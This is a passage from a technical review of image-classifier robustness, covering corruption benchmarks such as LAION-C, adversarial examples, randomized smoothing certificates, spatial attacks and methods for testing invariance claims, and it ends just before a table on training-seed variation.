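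*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that models trained on computer-generated images are much less robust to common corruptions than models trained on real ones, and attributes the difference to the noise and blur that real photographs already contain. SynCLR, trained on generated images, classified 80% of clean images and 43% of images with shot noise correctly. DINOv2, trained on real images, scored 84% and 73%. But MAE, also trained on real images, fell from 68% to 34%, a slightly larger relative drop than SynCLR's, so the training method evidently matters too. Generated images also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to noise.

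Researchers can restore a clean separation between training and test by changing the test, as Li and colleagues did, or by changing the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues selected large subsets of LAION that exclude the visual styles in certain test sets, so that a test on paintings or sketches, for example, uses a style absent from training.

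### LAION-C

LAION-C consists of six distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be too strange to appear often even on the web:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the image with another photograph of about the same average colour.
- *Glitched* displaces parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image with short coloured strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
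- *Stickers* scatters up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five severities. The test images come from ImageNet and belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing is right 6.25% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 people looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and picked a class. They practised on other distortions, so the test distortions were new to them too.

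The table compares ResNet-50 and the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, with the human participants. The "best human" column gives the highest human score on each distortion, so the scores in it may come from different people.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average human | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
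| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

On LAION-C, EVA averaged 12 points above the best humans, and GPT-4o and Gemini were close behind the best humans at 54.1% and 50.2%. When Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar noise in 2018, performance was close to chance. Familiarity with ImageNet-C's corruptions cannot explain all of the progress since then, because LAION-C's distortions are quite different.

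EVA's lead comes entirely from three distortions. The best humans were still ahead on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though another version of EVA came close to them on glitches and beat them on vertical lines. EVA's large lead on stickers and geometric shapes may come from its training, in which the network had to fill in hidden parts of each image. Li and colleagues suggest that this prepares a model for partly covered objects. If so, stickers and geometric shapes are not fully held out for EVA, however rare they are on the web. BEiT, which trained in a similar way, reached 44% on stickers but only 12% on geometric shapes, so hiding parts of the images cannot be the whole explanation.

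High accuracy on these images also doesn't mean a model recognises the object as a person would. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models identify it from the visible background. The models' mistakes also differed from people's, with agreement below about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

A model could also fail a test because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to identify the class. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the LAION-C distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Most images therefore still contain enough information, although the retrained model may use cues that people would not. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on these distortions, because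 LAION-C would then no longer test models on unfamiliar distortions.

### Whether artificial tests predict performance in use

LAION-C can be criticized as unrealistic because no camera will produce a picture made of stickers. A car maker wants to know how a system copes with fog, but web collections already contain many foggy images. Choosing distortions that are new to a model can therefore make a test less relevant to its use. Li and colleagues accept the lack of realism in exchange for novelty and treat the distortions as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general. They did not test whether LAION-C scores predict performance in use.

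Model rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C agree only moderately. Among 40 models that do reasonably well on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both.

Even realistic-looking corruptions don't consistently predict how models perform in real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same collection of street photographs. It compares each model's score under artificial corruptions with its score on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

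| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to how realistic it is, as well as to how novel it is. The high average correlation may also partly reflect model quality, since better models tend to score higher on every kind of image. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can reliably substitute for real conditions when comparing models overall, but the results for fog and night don't support using a single corruption to predict performance under the condition it imitates.

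Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to measure how unusual a perturbation is by its effect on people. They argue that people have no fixed training set to compare with, and that severity settings mean different things for different corruptions. Their score compares human accuracy on distorted and undistorted images:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

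l is the log-odds of a correct answer, the bar means an average over participants, and s is the standard deviation for undistorted images. If average accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the log-odds fall from about 2.9 to 1.1. With s = 0.5, the score is then about −3.7.

Xu and colleagues sorted 65 combinations of distortion and severity into four groups by this score. In the most extreme group, people did no better than chance. A network's failure on that group is weak evidence about its invariance, because people can't recognise the objects either. But the score doesn't measure whether a perturbation is new to a particular model. The luminance checkerboard is hard for people and almost trivial for EVA, and another distortion could be easy for people and new to a model. A good test perturbation leaves the object recognisable and is unfamiliar to the model.

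### Retraining without the overlap

Retraining the model without the augmentations that resemble the test checks for overlap more directly. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* for a factory inspection system that looks for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a compartment with two pushpins instead of one. Its classifier learns from photographs of correct products and from versions that an image generator has edited to add such mistakes.

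At test time, Efe and Temizel left some images unchanged and randomly darkened others by up to 60% or shrank them by up to 15%. Their full training recipe included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges, so good results could come from having trained on those changes. To check this, they trained a second version without those augmentations. The table shows how often each system scores a randomly chosen faulty product as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. CSAD and SALAD are leading systems that score a product at least partly by its distance from normal examples.

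| System | Unperturbed images | Perturbed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without overlapping augmentations | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |

The overlapping augmentations raised both scores by less than two points and did not make the system more stable. Perturbation lowered its score by 0.8 points with them and 0.7 points without them. If Efe and Temizel had tested only the full recipe, nobody could have ruled out that its stability came from training on the test perturbations.

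Efe and Temizel's second version may still not count as a test on held-out perturbations, because it kept augmentation with blur, noise, compression and reduced resolution. One of the blurs, zoom blur, mixes copies of the image at slightly different sizes, so it may have helped the classifier handle changes of size. Efe and Temizel acknowledge that the remaining augmentations may have contributed to the robustness.

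The classifier also started from the weights of DINOv3, which had already trained on about 1.7 billion images, surely including dark pictures and objects of many sizes. Removing an augmentation from the last stage of training does not remove similar images from the earlier stages. The experiment therefore shows that the stability does not depend on the brightness and shrinking augmentations, but the stability may still come from the other augmentations or from pretraining.

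## Random perturbations and worst-case ones

In most of the tests so far, a program drew the noise or the angle at random, and the score was an average over its draws. Step 5 of the argument replaces the random draw with an adversary, who knows the image and picks the most damaging perturbation within some limit. For a set T of allowed perturbations, the two kinds of accuracy are

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{P}_{x,y,t}\big[f(t(x))=y\big], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{P}_{x,y}\big[f(t(x))=y \text{ for every } t \in T\big]$$

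If a network misclassifies each image under only one of many allowed perturbations, its average-case accuracy is high but its worst-case accuracy is zero. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that simple geometry links the two kinds of accuracy. Suppose the inputs that a network gets wrong fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary lies at distance d from the clean image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That component is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the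 probability that a standard normal number falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. This noise typically moves a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by about 39, nearly 170 times as far. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, whereas an adversary moves the image straight towards it. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

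Noise training can push the nearest error farther away by lowering the error rate μ, but the distance grows slowly. Cutting μ from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ under noise with σ = 0.6 for its nearest error to lie more than 5 away. Real networks have much higher error rates. One they trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

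### How well a half-space describes real errors

A network's errors need not lie behind a flat boundary. A network could instead err on every input more than 38.96 from the clean image and on no others. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 38.80, give or take 0.07, and exceeds 38.96 about 1% of the time. This network would therefore also have an error rate of 1%, but its nearest error would be 39 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin region of errors could reach almost to the clean image and hardly affect the error rate.

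Ford and colleagues therefore checked the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the σ that gives an error rate of 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. For ordinary and noise-trained networks, most images lay close to the predicted line. The largest departure came from a network trained on the results of such attacks (adversarial training), whose nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

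Single images can depart much more from the formula. Under noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest error should then be at a distance of 0.246. A search for that class found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

A related theorem, which follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for errors of any shape. If the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. In the imagined network above, a typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, although the clean image is 39 from one.

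A network can also be robust to attacks without being robust to noise. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that seems to set faint pixel values to zero, which removes small changes to the black background. It withstood small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

### Losses on fog and contrast

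Ford and colleagues also compared how accurate models were on corrupted images after noise training and after adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. For noise training, they drew a new σ for each image, between zero and the maximum shown.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
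| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Milder noise training raised the overall average by five points but lowered results by 19 points on fog and 33 on contrast. Noise training and adversarial training both improved results on noise and pixelation and worsened them on fog and contrast, as the frequency account predicts. Noise training made the networks more resistant to attacks, though less so than adversarial training did. Rusak and colleagues also measured a modest gain under very weak attacks.

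On ImageNet, the result depended on how the test images were stored. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, noise training lowered an InceptionV3 network's accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. Both losses nearly vanished on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the corrupted images as JPEGs. The benefit on Gaussian noise also shrank. Noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. People can barely see the effect of the compression. Comparisons of noise-trained networks across studies are therefore reliable only if the studies used the same version of the ImageNet-C images.

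### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn accuracy under random noise into a guarantee against an adversary. They build a new classifier g from an existing network f. To classify an image, g adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the class f predicts most often.

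Suppose f assigns class A to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other class to more than a share p_B. Then g provably returns A for every image within a distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

of the original. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all networks with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes has errors that fill a half-space in the direction of δ. Its share of votes for A falls to

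$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network keeps at least as many votes. The guarantee is also the best possible, because this worst network has the same p_A and p_B and does change its answer just beyond R.

This is the same distance as in Ford and colleagues' formula, with μ = 1 − p_A. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, f has an error at a distance of 0.23 under the half-space approximation, and the theorem guarantees that g will not change its answer within 0.23. The guarantee holds for any network because the half-space, which was only an approximation in the formula, is the worst case in the theorem.

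Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified the same way, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because a finite sample cannot rule out rare errors. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

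The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of g on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A shift of length 1.0 could turn one value from black to full brightness, or change 100 values by 25 of the 255 brightness steps each. Larger radii need stronger noise, which destroys more of the image and lowers accuracy.

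The theorem holds however f is trained, but the radius is useful only if f classifies most noisy copies correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues train f on Gaussian noise with the same σ that g uses. If this raises p_A from 0.80 to 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.42 to 1.16. Noise training therefore contributes to worst-case stability, although the guarantee itself comes from the vote over noisy copies.

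### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only g, so an engineer who trains a network on noise and then runs it once per image, without the vote, has no guarantee.

It also measures changes only by their total length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Many attacks instead limit the change to each pixel value. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps gives a length of 12, far beyond the radii in the table. *GSmooth* (2022) cites earlier proofs that smoothing becomes less effective under per-pixel limits as the number of pixels grows.

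Affine transforms are even harder to cover with a guarantee of this kind. By the earlier estimate, shifting a photograph by one pixel moves it a distance of about 19 in the space of images, so a radius of 1.16 covers only a small fraction of a one-pixel shift. A guarantee for rotations or shifts has to be stated in degrees or pixels instead.

### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

For affine transforms, a rotation and a shift involve only three numbers, so an adversary can try every combination on a grid. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested 31 angles between −30° and 30° with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, or 775 combinations per image. They compared standard training with random augmentation, which applies one random transform from the same range at each step, and worst-of-10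 training, which draws ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long.

| Data and training | Clean images | Random transform | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
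| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation almost closed the gap between accuracy on clean and randomly transformed images, but the adversary still found a transform that the model misclassified for 41% of images. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised accuracy under random transforms by five points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-10 training gave much higher worst-case accuracy without that loss. On MNIST, random augmentation was nearly enough by itself, raising worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%.

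The remaining errors are concentrated in a minority of images. The augmented CIFAR-10 network misclassified 9% of randomly transformed images, yet it classified 59% of images correctly under all 775 combinations of transforms. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so for almost no images.

Content lost at the edges of the frame does not explain the adversary's success. Engstrom and colleagues padded the ImageNet photographs so that nothing left the frame, then trained and tested a standard network on the padded images. Its worst-case accuracy was 15.4%, even lower than without padding.

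A network can appear robust to rotation only because the attack was unsuitable. Gradient-based search, the usual tool for finding damaging pixel changes, left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy. Ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%, and the full grid to 2.8%. Gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many small peaks as a function of angle and shift.

Voting also helps against these transforms. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and returned the most common class. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower, because the worst angle may lie between two points of the grid.

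### Certificates for rotations and other transforms

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the Gaussian noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. If rotating by β and then by γ were the same as rotating by β + γ, the smoothing theorem would apply to rotations, with the radius in degrees. With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the prediction would be guaranteed to stay the same for all rotations of up to 38°.

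Real rotations do not add up in this way. Turning an image by 10° and then by 20° gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30°, because the program interpolates twice. Fischer and colleagues bound the size of this difference by E. They also smooth each rotated copy over pixel noise, so that a difference of up to E cannot change its class. On ImageNet, this took 50 random angles with 2,500 noisy copies each, or 125,000 classifications per image.

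In their corrected results, Fischer and colleagues certified rotations of up to 30° for 16% of ImageNet images at best, and for 50% on an easier ten-class version. Finding the largest interpolation error over all angles took too much computation for such large images, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. Strictly, these ImageNet certificates therefore cover only random rotations, not ones an adversary chooses.

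Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, remove this restriction by a different route:

1. They divide the range of rotations into closely spaced angles.
2. They calculate a distance M such that every rotation in the range lies within M, in pixel space, of the image at one of these angles.
3. They apply ordinary pixel smoothing at each angle and check that the class is always the same and the certified radius always exceeds M.

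If the check succeeds, the prediction is constant over the whole range, including the angles in between. Robustness to Gaussian noise therefore helps certify rotations, because it only has to cover the small gaps between neighbouring angles.

Scaling works the same way. TSS smooths directly over the parameter for changes that add up exactly, such as brightness, blur and whole-pixel shifts. The table gives ImageNet results, and its last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attacks tried, for the TSS model and for an ordinary network with 74.4% clean accuracy.

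| Allowed change | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certified TSS model is far more robust than the ordinary network. For rotation, the two are about equally accurate under attack, and for scaling the ordinary network is 13 points more accurate. The certificates are still useful because a stronger attack might lower the ordinary network's scores but cannot take the TSS model below its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the TSS model is 69.4% accurate under attack by rotations of up to 30°, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network.

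### Robustness to pixel changes and to movement

Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained against small pixel changes. Its accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for a standard network.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Their example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong input close to y, and many weak inputs that are mostly noise but correlate slightly with y. If there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, their sum has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time. A strong input with mean y and standard deviation 1/3 is just as accurate on its own.

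An adversary who changes every input by 0.06 turns the average sum from 300y to −300y, so a classifier that uses the weak inputs is nearly always wrong. The strong input's value barely changes. But if the inputs form a grid, like pixels, a small shift or rotation can move the strong input. Its value is about 1, which does not stand out among weak inputs with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that depends on its position fails. The shift or rotation hardly changes the sum of the weak inputs. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do much better than guessing on average over the two attacks, provided the strong input can move to enough different places.

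Training against two kinds of attack involved a smaller trade-off on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST's handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against pixel changes of up to 4 brightness steps and another against rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They then tested both networks on whichever attack was more damaging for each image. The first network's accuracy fell to 8.7%, from 71.0% under pixel changes alone, and the second's fell to zero. A third network, trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image, reached 65.7%. That is about five points below the 71.0% that would have been possible without a trade-off, compared with a gap of about eight points on MNIST.

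An adversary can also mix the attacks, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. Mixing them lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Training on each perturbation separately therefore does not ensure that a network is stable when they are combined.

### Certified and empirical results in 2025 and 2026

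Smoothing no longer requires a classifier trained on noisy images. Researchers now usually remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to predict the noise in an image, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows f to be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

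The denoiser still leaves errors in the image, and they grow with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore train the classifier on perturbed copies that have been denoised, choosing the noise adversarially so that the remaining errors mislead the classifier as much as possible. They report the best certified accuracies up to that time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. One cause is that the usual method applies the same noise level σ to every image, although weak noise works better for small radii and strong noise for large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to replace this single noise level.

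*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no noise. It builds networks whose output can never change by more than the distance the input moves. If the sign of the output decides between two classes and the output is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the prediction. This design limits the network's slopes everywhere, whereas noise training penalises them only on average and near the training images. The certificate also holds with certainty rather than with very high probability, and it needs no sampling.

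Such networks used to be small, and their accuracy on ImageNet was poor. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

Recent experiments using attacks rather than certificates confirm that the direction of the noise matters. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to an inner layer of small networks that classify pictures of clothing. They compared independent noise with noise whose covariance matched how a given perturbation changes that layer's values.

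| Test | No noise | Independent noise | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gradient-based attack | 0% | 24% | 55% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |

Independent noise gave some protection against the attack and none against motion blur. Matched noise did better, as we would expect from the penalty ½ tr(JΣJᵀ), because it acts along the directions in which the perturbation moves the features. The accuracies under attack were measured with particular attacks on a small network, and a stronger attack could lower them. Noise matched to one attack also protected against others, as did noise matched to the network's response to Gaussian noise in the image. But Preble and colleagues found that noise matched to one natural change, such as motion blur, gave little or no protection against most other natural changes.

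## How to test an invariance claim

"The network is robust to rotation" is too vague to test. Anyone who makes a claim of this kind needs to specify five things:

1. *What stays the same:* the predicted class, the class probabilities, or the features of a particular layer.
2. *The perturbations:* their type, their range, and how often each strength occurs.
3. *The inputs:* for example, new photographs from the same source as the training data, or photographs from the place where the system will run.
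4. *The tolerance:* how much change is acceptable, and on what share of inputs.
5. *Average or worst case:* whether a program draws the perturbation at random or an adversary picks it.

Each kind of claim needs its own test, and some popular tests support a weaker claim than the one people draw from them:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are stable under the training perturbations | Low prediction-change rate on new images, reported with accuracy | Low training loss, or the same accuracy before and after the perturbation |
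| Features are stable | Small movement of the features relative to the distance between different images | Stable predictions |
| Stability extends to stronger perturbations | Results at several severities beyond the trained range | An average dominated by severities within the range |
| Stability extends to other perturbations | Results on several dissimilar families, listed separately | A benchmark average that includes close relatives of the training perturbations |
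| Stability holds in the worst case | A certificate, or a fine grid search if the perturbation has only a few parameters | Any number of random draws, or the failure of one attack |

The right way to measure invariance in a model's features depends on the perturbation. Kvinge and colleagues' deviation measure averages over a group of transforms, and they note that it does not cover changes without a known group, such as a new background. For noise, or for rotations limited to 15°, a tester can instead compare the features of each perturbed copy with those of the clean image.

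Measurements of feature invariance also do not carry over easily from one dataset or transform to another. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the internal values of convolutional networks vary under affine transforms. The pattern of invariance hardly depended on the random starting weights but changed with the dataset and the transform, so a measurement on rotated digits cannot replace one on scaled photographs.

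### Choosing the perturbations

An invariance test should cover several severities. For a network trained on rotations of up to 15°, a tester might use 5°, 10°, 15°, 20°, 30°, 45° and 90° and plot the prediction-change rate against the angle. A sharp rise just beyond 15° would mean that the learned invariance extends little beyond the trained range. A noise test should likewise include σ values above the largest used in training.

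Rotation also blurs the image slightly and can leave black corners. Rotating an image by 15° and then back is a useful control, because it leaves the object upright but keeps the blur and the damage at the edges. If this changes the prediction nearly as often as a single rotation does, the angle isn't the main cause of the changed predictions.

People who train on noise and affine transforms should also test the two together, since stability under each one separately does not guarantee stability under both. The order matters. In the earlier example of bilinear interpolation, a rotated pixel was a weighted average of four neighbours, with weights of 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. If those neighbours already contain independent noise, the averaging multiplies its standard deviation by

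$$\sqrt{0.54^2+0.36^2+0.06^2+0.04^2} \approx 0.65$$

Noise added before the rotation is therefore about a third weaker at that pixel when it reaches the network, and neighbouring pixels share some of it. A tilted camera rotates the scene before the sensor adds noise, whereas software that straightens a noisy photograph rotates it afterwards. The test should apply rotation and noise in the order they occur in use.

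To test transfer to other perturbations, a tester needs two separate sets of perturbation families, as Mintun and colleagues recommend. The tester uses one set to choose σ, the range of angles and the other training settings, and the other set for a single final test. The two sets should be dissimilar from each other and from the training perturbations. For example, tuning on defocus blur and then reporting results on zoom blur mostly repeats the same test, because the two blurs are similar.

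### Choosing the networks to compare

A network's stability is evidence that augmentation worked only if a comparison network trained without augmentation is less stable. The two networks should have the same design, data, training length and starting weights. Starting weights are easy to overlook, but they can affect invariance. When Kvinge and colleagues trained networks to recognise ships in satellite images, those that started from random weights learned features more invariant to rotation than those that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

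Even carefully matched networks usually differ in clean accuracy, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows why this confuses the comparison. In its example, network A's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on changed ones, while network B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the changed images only because it started 10 points higher. Comparing the drops doesn't fully solve the problem, because a classifier already near chance can hardly get less accurate.

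Taori and colleagues instead ask what accuracy an ordinary network would have had. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ImageNet networks with no special robustness training on both sets of images and fitted a line β, after rescaling the axes to allow for the limits at 0 and 100%. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

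Suppose ordinary networks with 74% clean accuracy usually reach 38% on corrupted images, and those with 76% usually reach 40%. Noise training lowers one network's clean accuracy from 76% to 74% and raises its accuracy on corrupted images from 40% to 41%. Its *effective* robustness, the gain on corrupted images over ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy, is 41 − 38 = 3 points. Its *relative* robustness, the gain on corrupted images over the original network, is 41 − 40 = 1 point.

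Taori and colleagues require both effective and relative robustness to be positive, because a method can raise effective robustness while making the network less accurate on both the original and the shifted data. This happened with adversarially trained networks on a test that uses the most damaging of several neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary network would have been the better choice.

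Fitting the line takes many networks. An approximation that needs fewer is to compare the augmented network with a smaller or less thoroughly trained baseline that has the same clean accuracy, though the expected accuracy may also depend on the network's design. This correction matters most for training with heavy noise, which can lower clean accuracy considerably.

Results on corrupted test images are weak evidence about robustness on new, unaltered photographs. Across the robustness-trained and large-data networks, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

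### Checking for insensitivity

Scoring an untrained network is a quick check on any stability score. If random weights score better than the trained network, as they did on Kvinge and colleagues' measure of output invariance, a network can score well by responding little to its input.

Training can also produce a network that scores high on invariance because it responds similarly to different objects. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) pairs each invariance score with a "uniformity" score, which is high when different objects produce the same pattern of internal values. Networks trained on transformed objects had the desired combination of high invariance and low uniformity. Some networks trained only on untransformed objects also had fairly high invariance, but their uniformity was high too. Without the uniformity score,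 these networks would have appeared to have learned invariance from data that contained no transforms.

### Several training runs

Two networks that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training data, can differ a good deal under perturbation. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. All corruptions are at the highest ImageNet-C severity.

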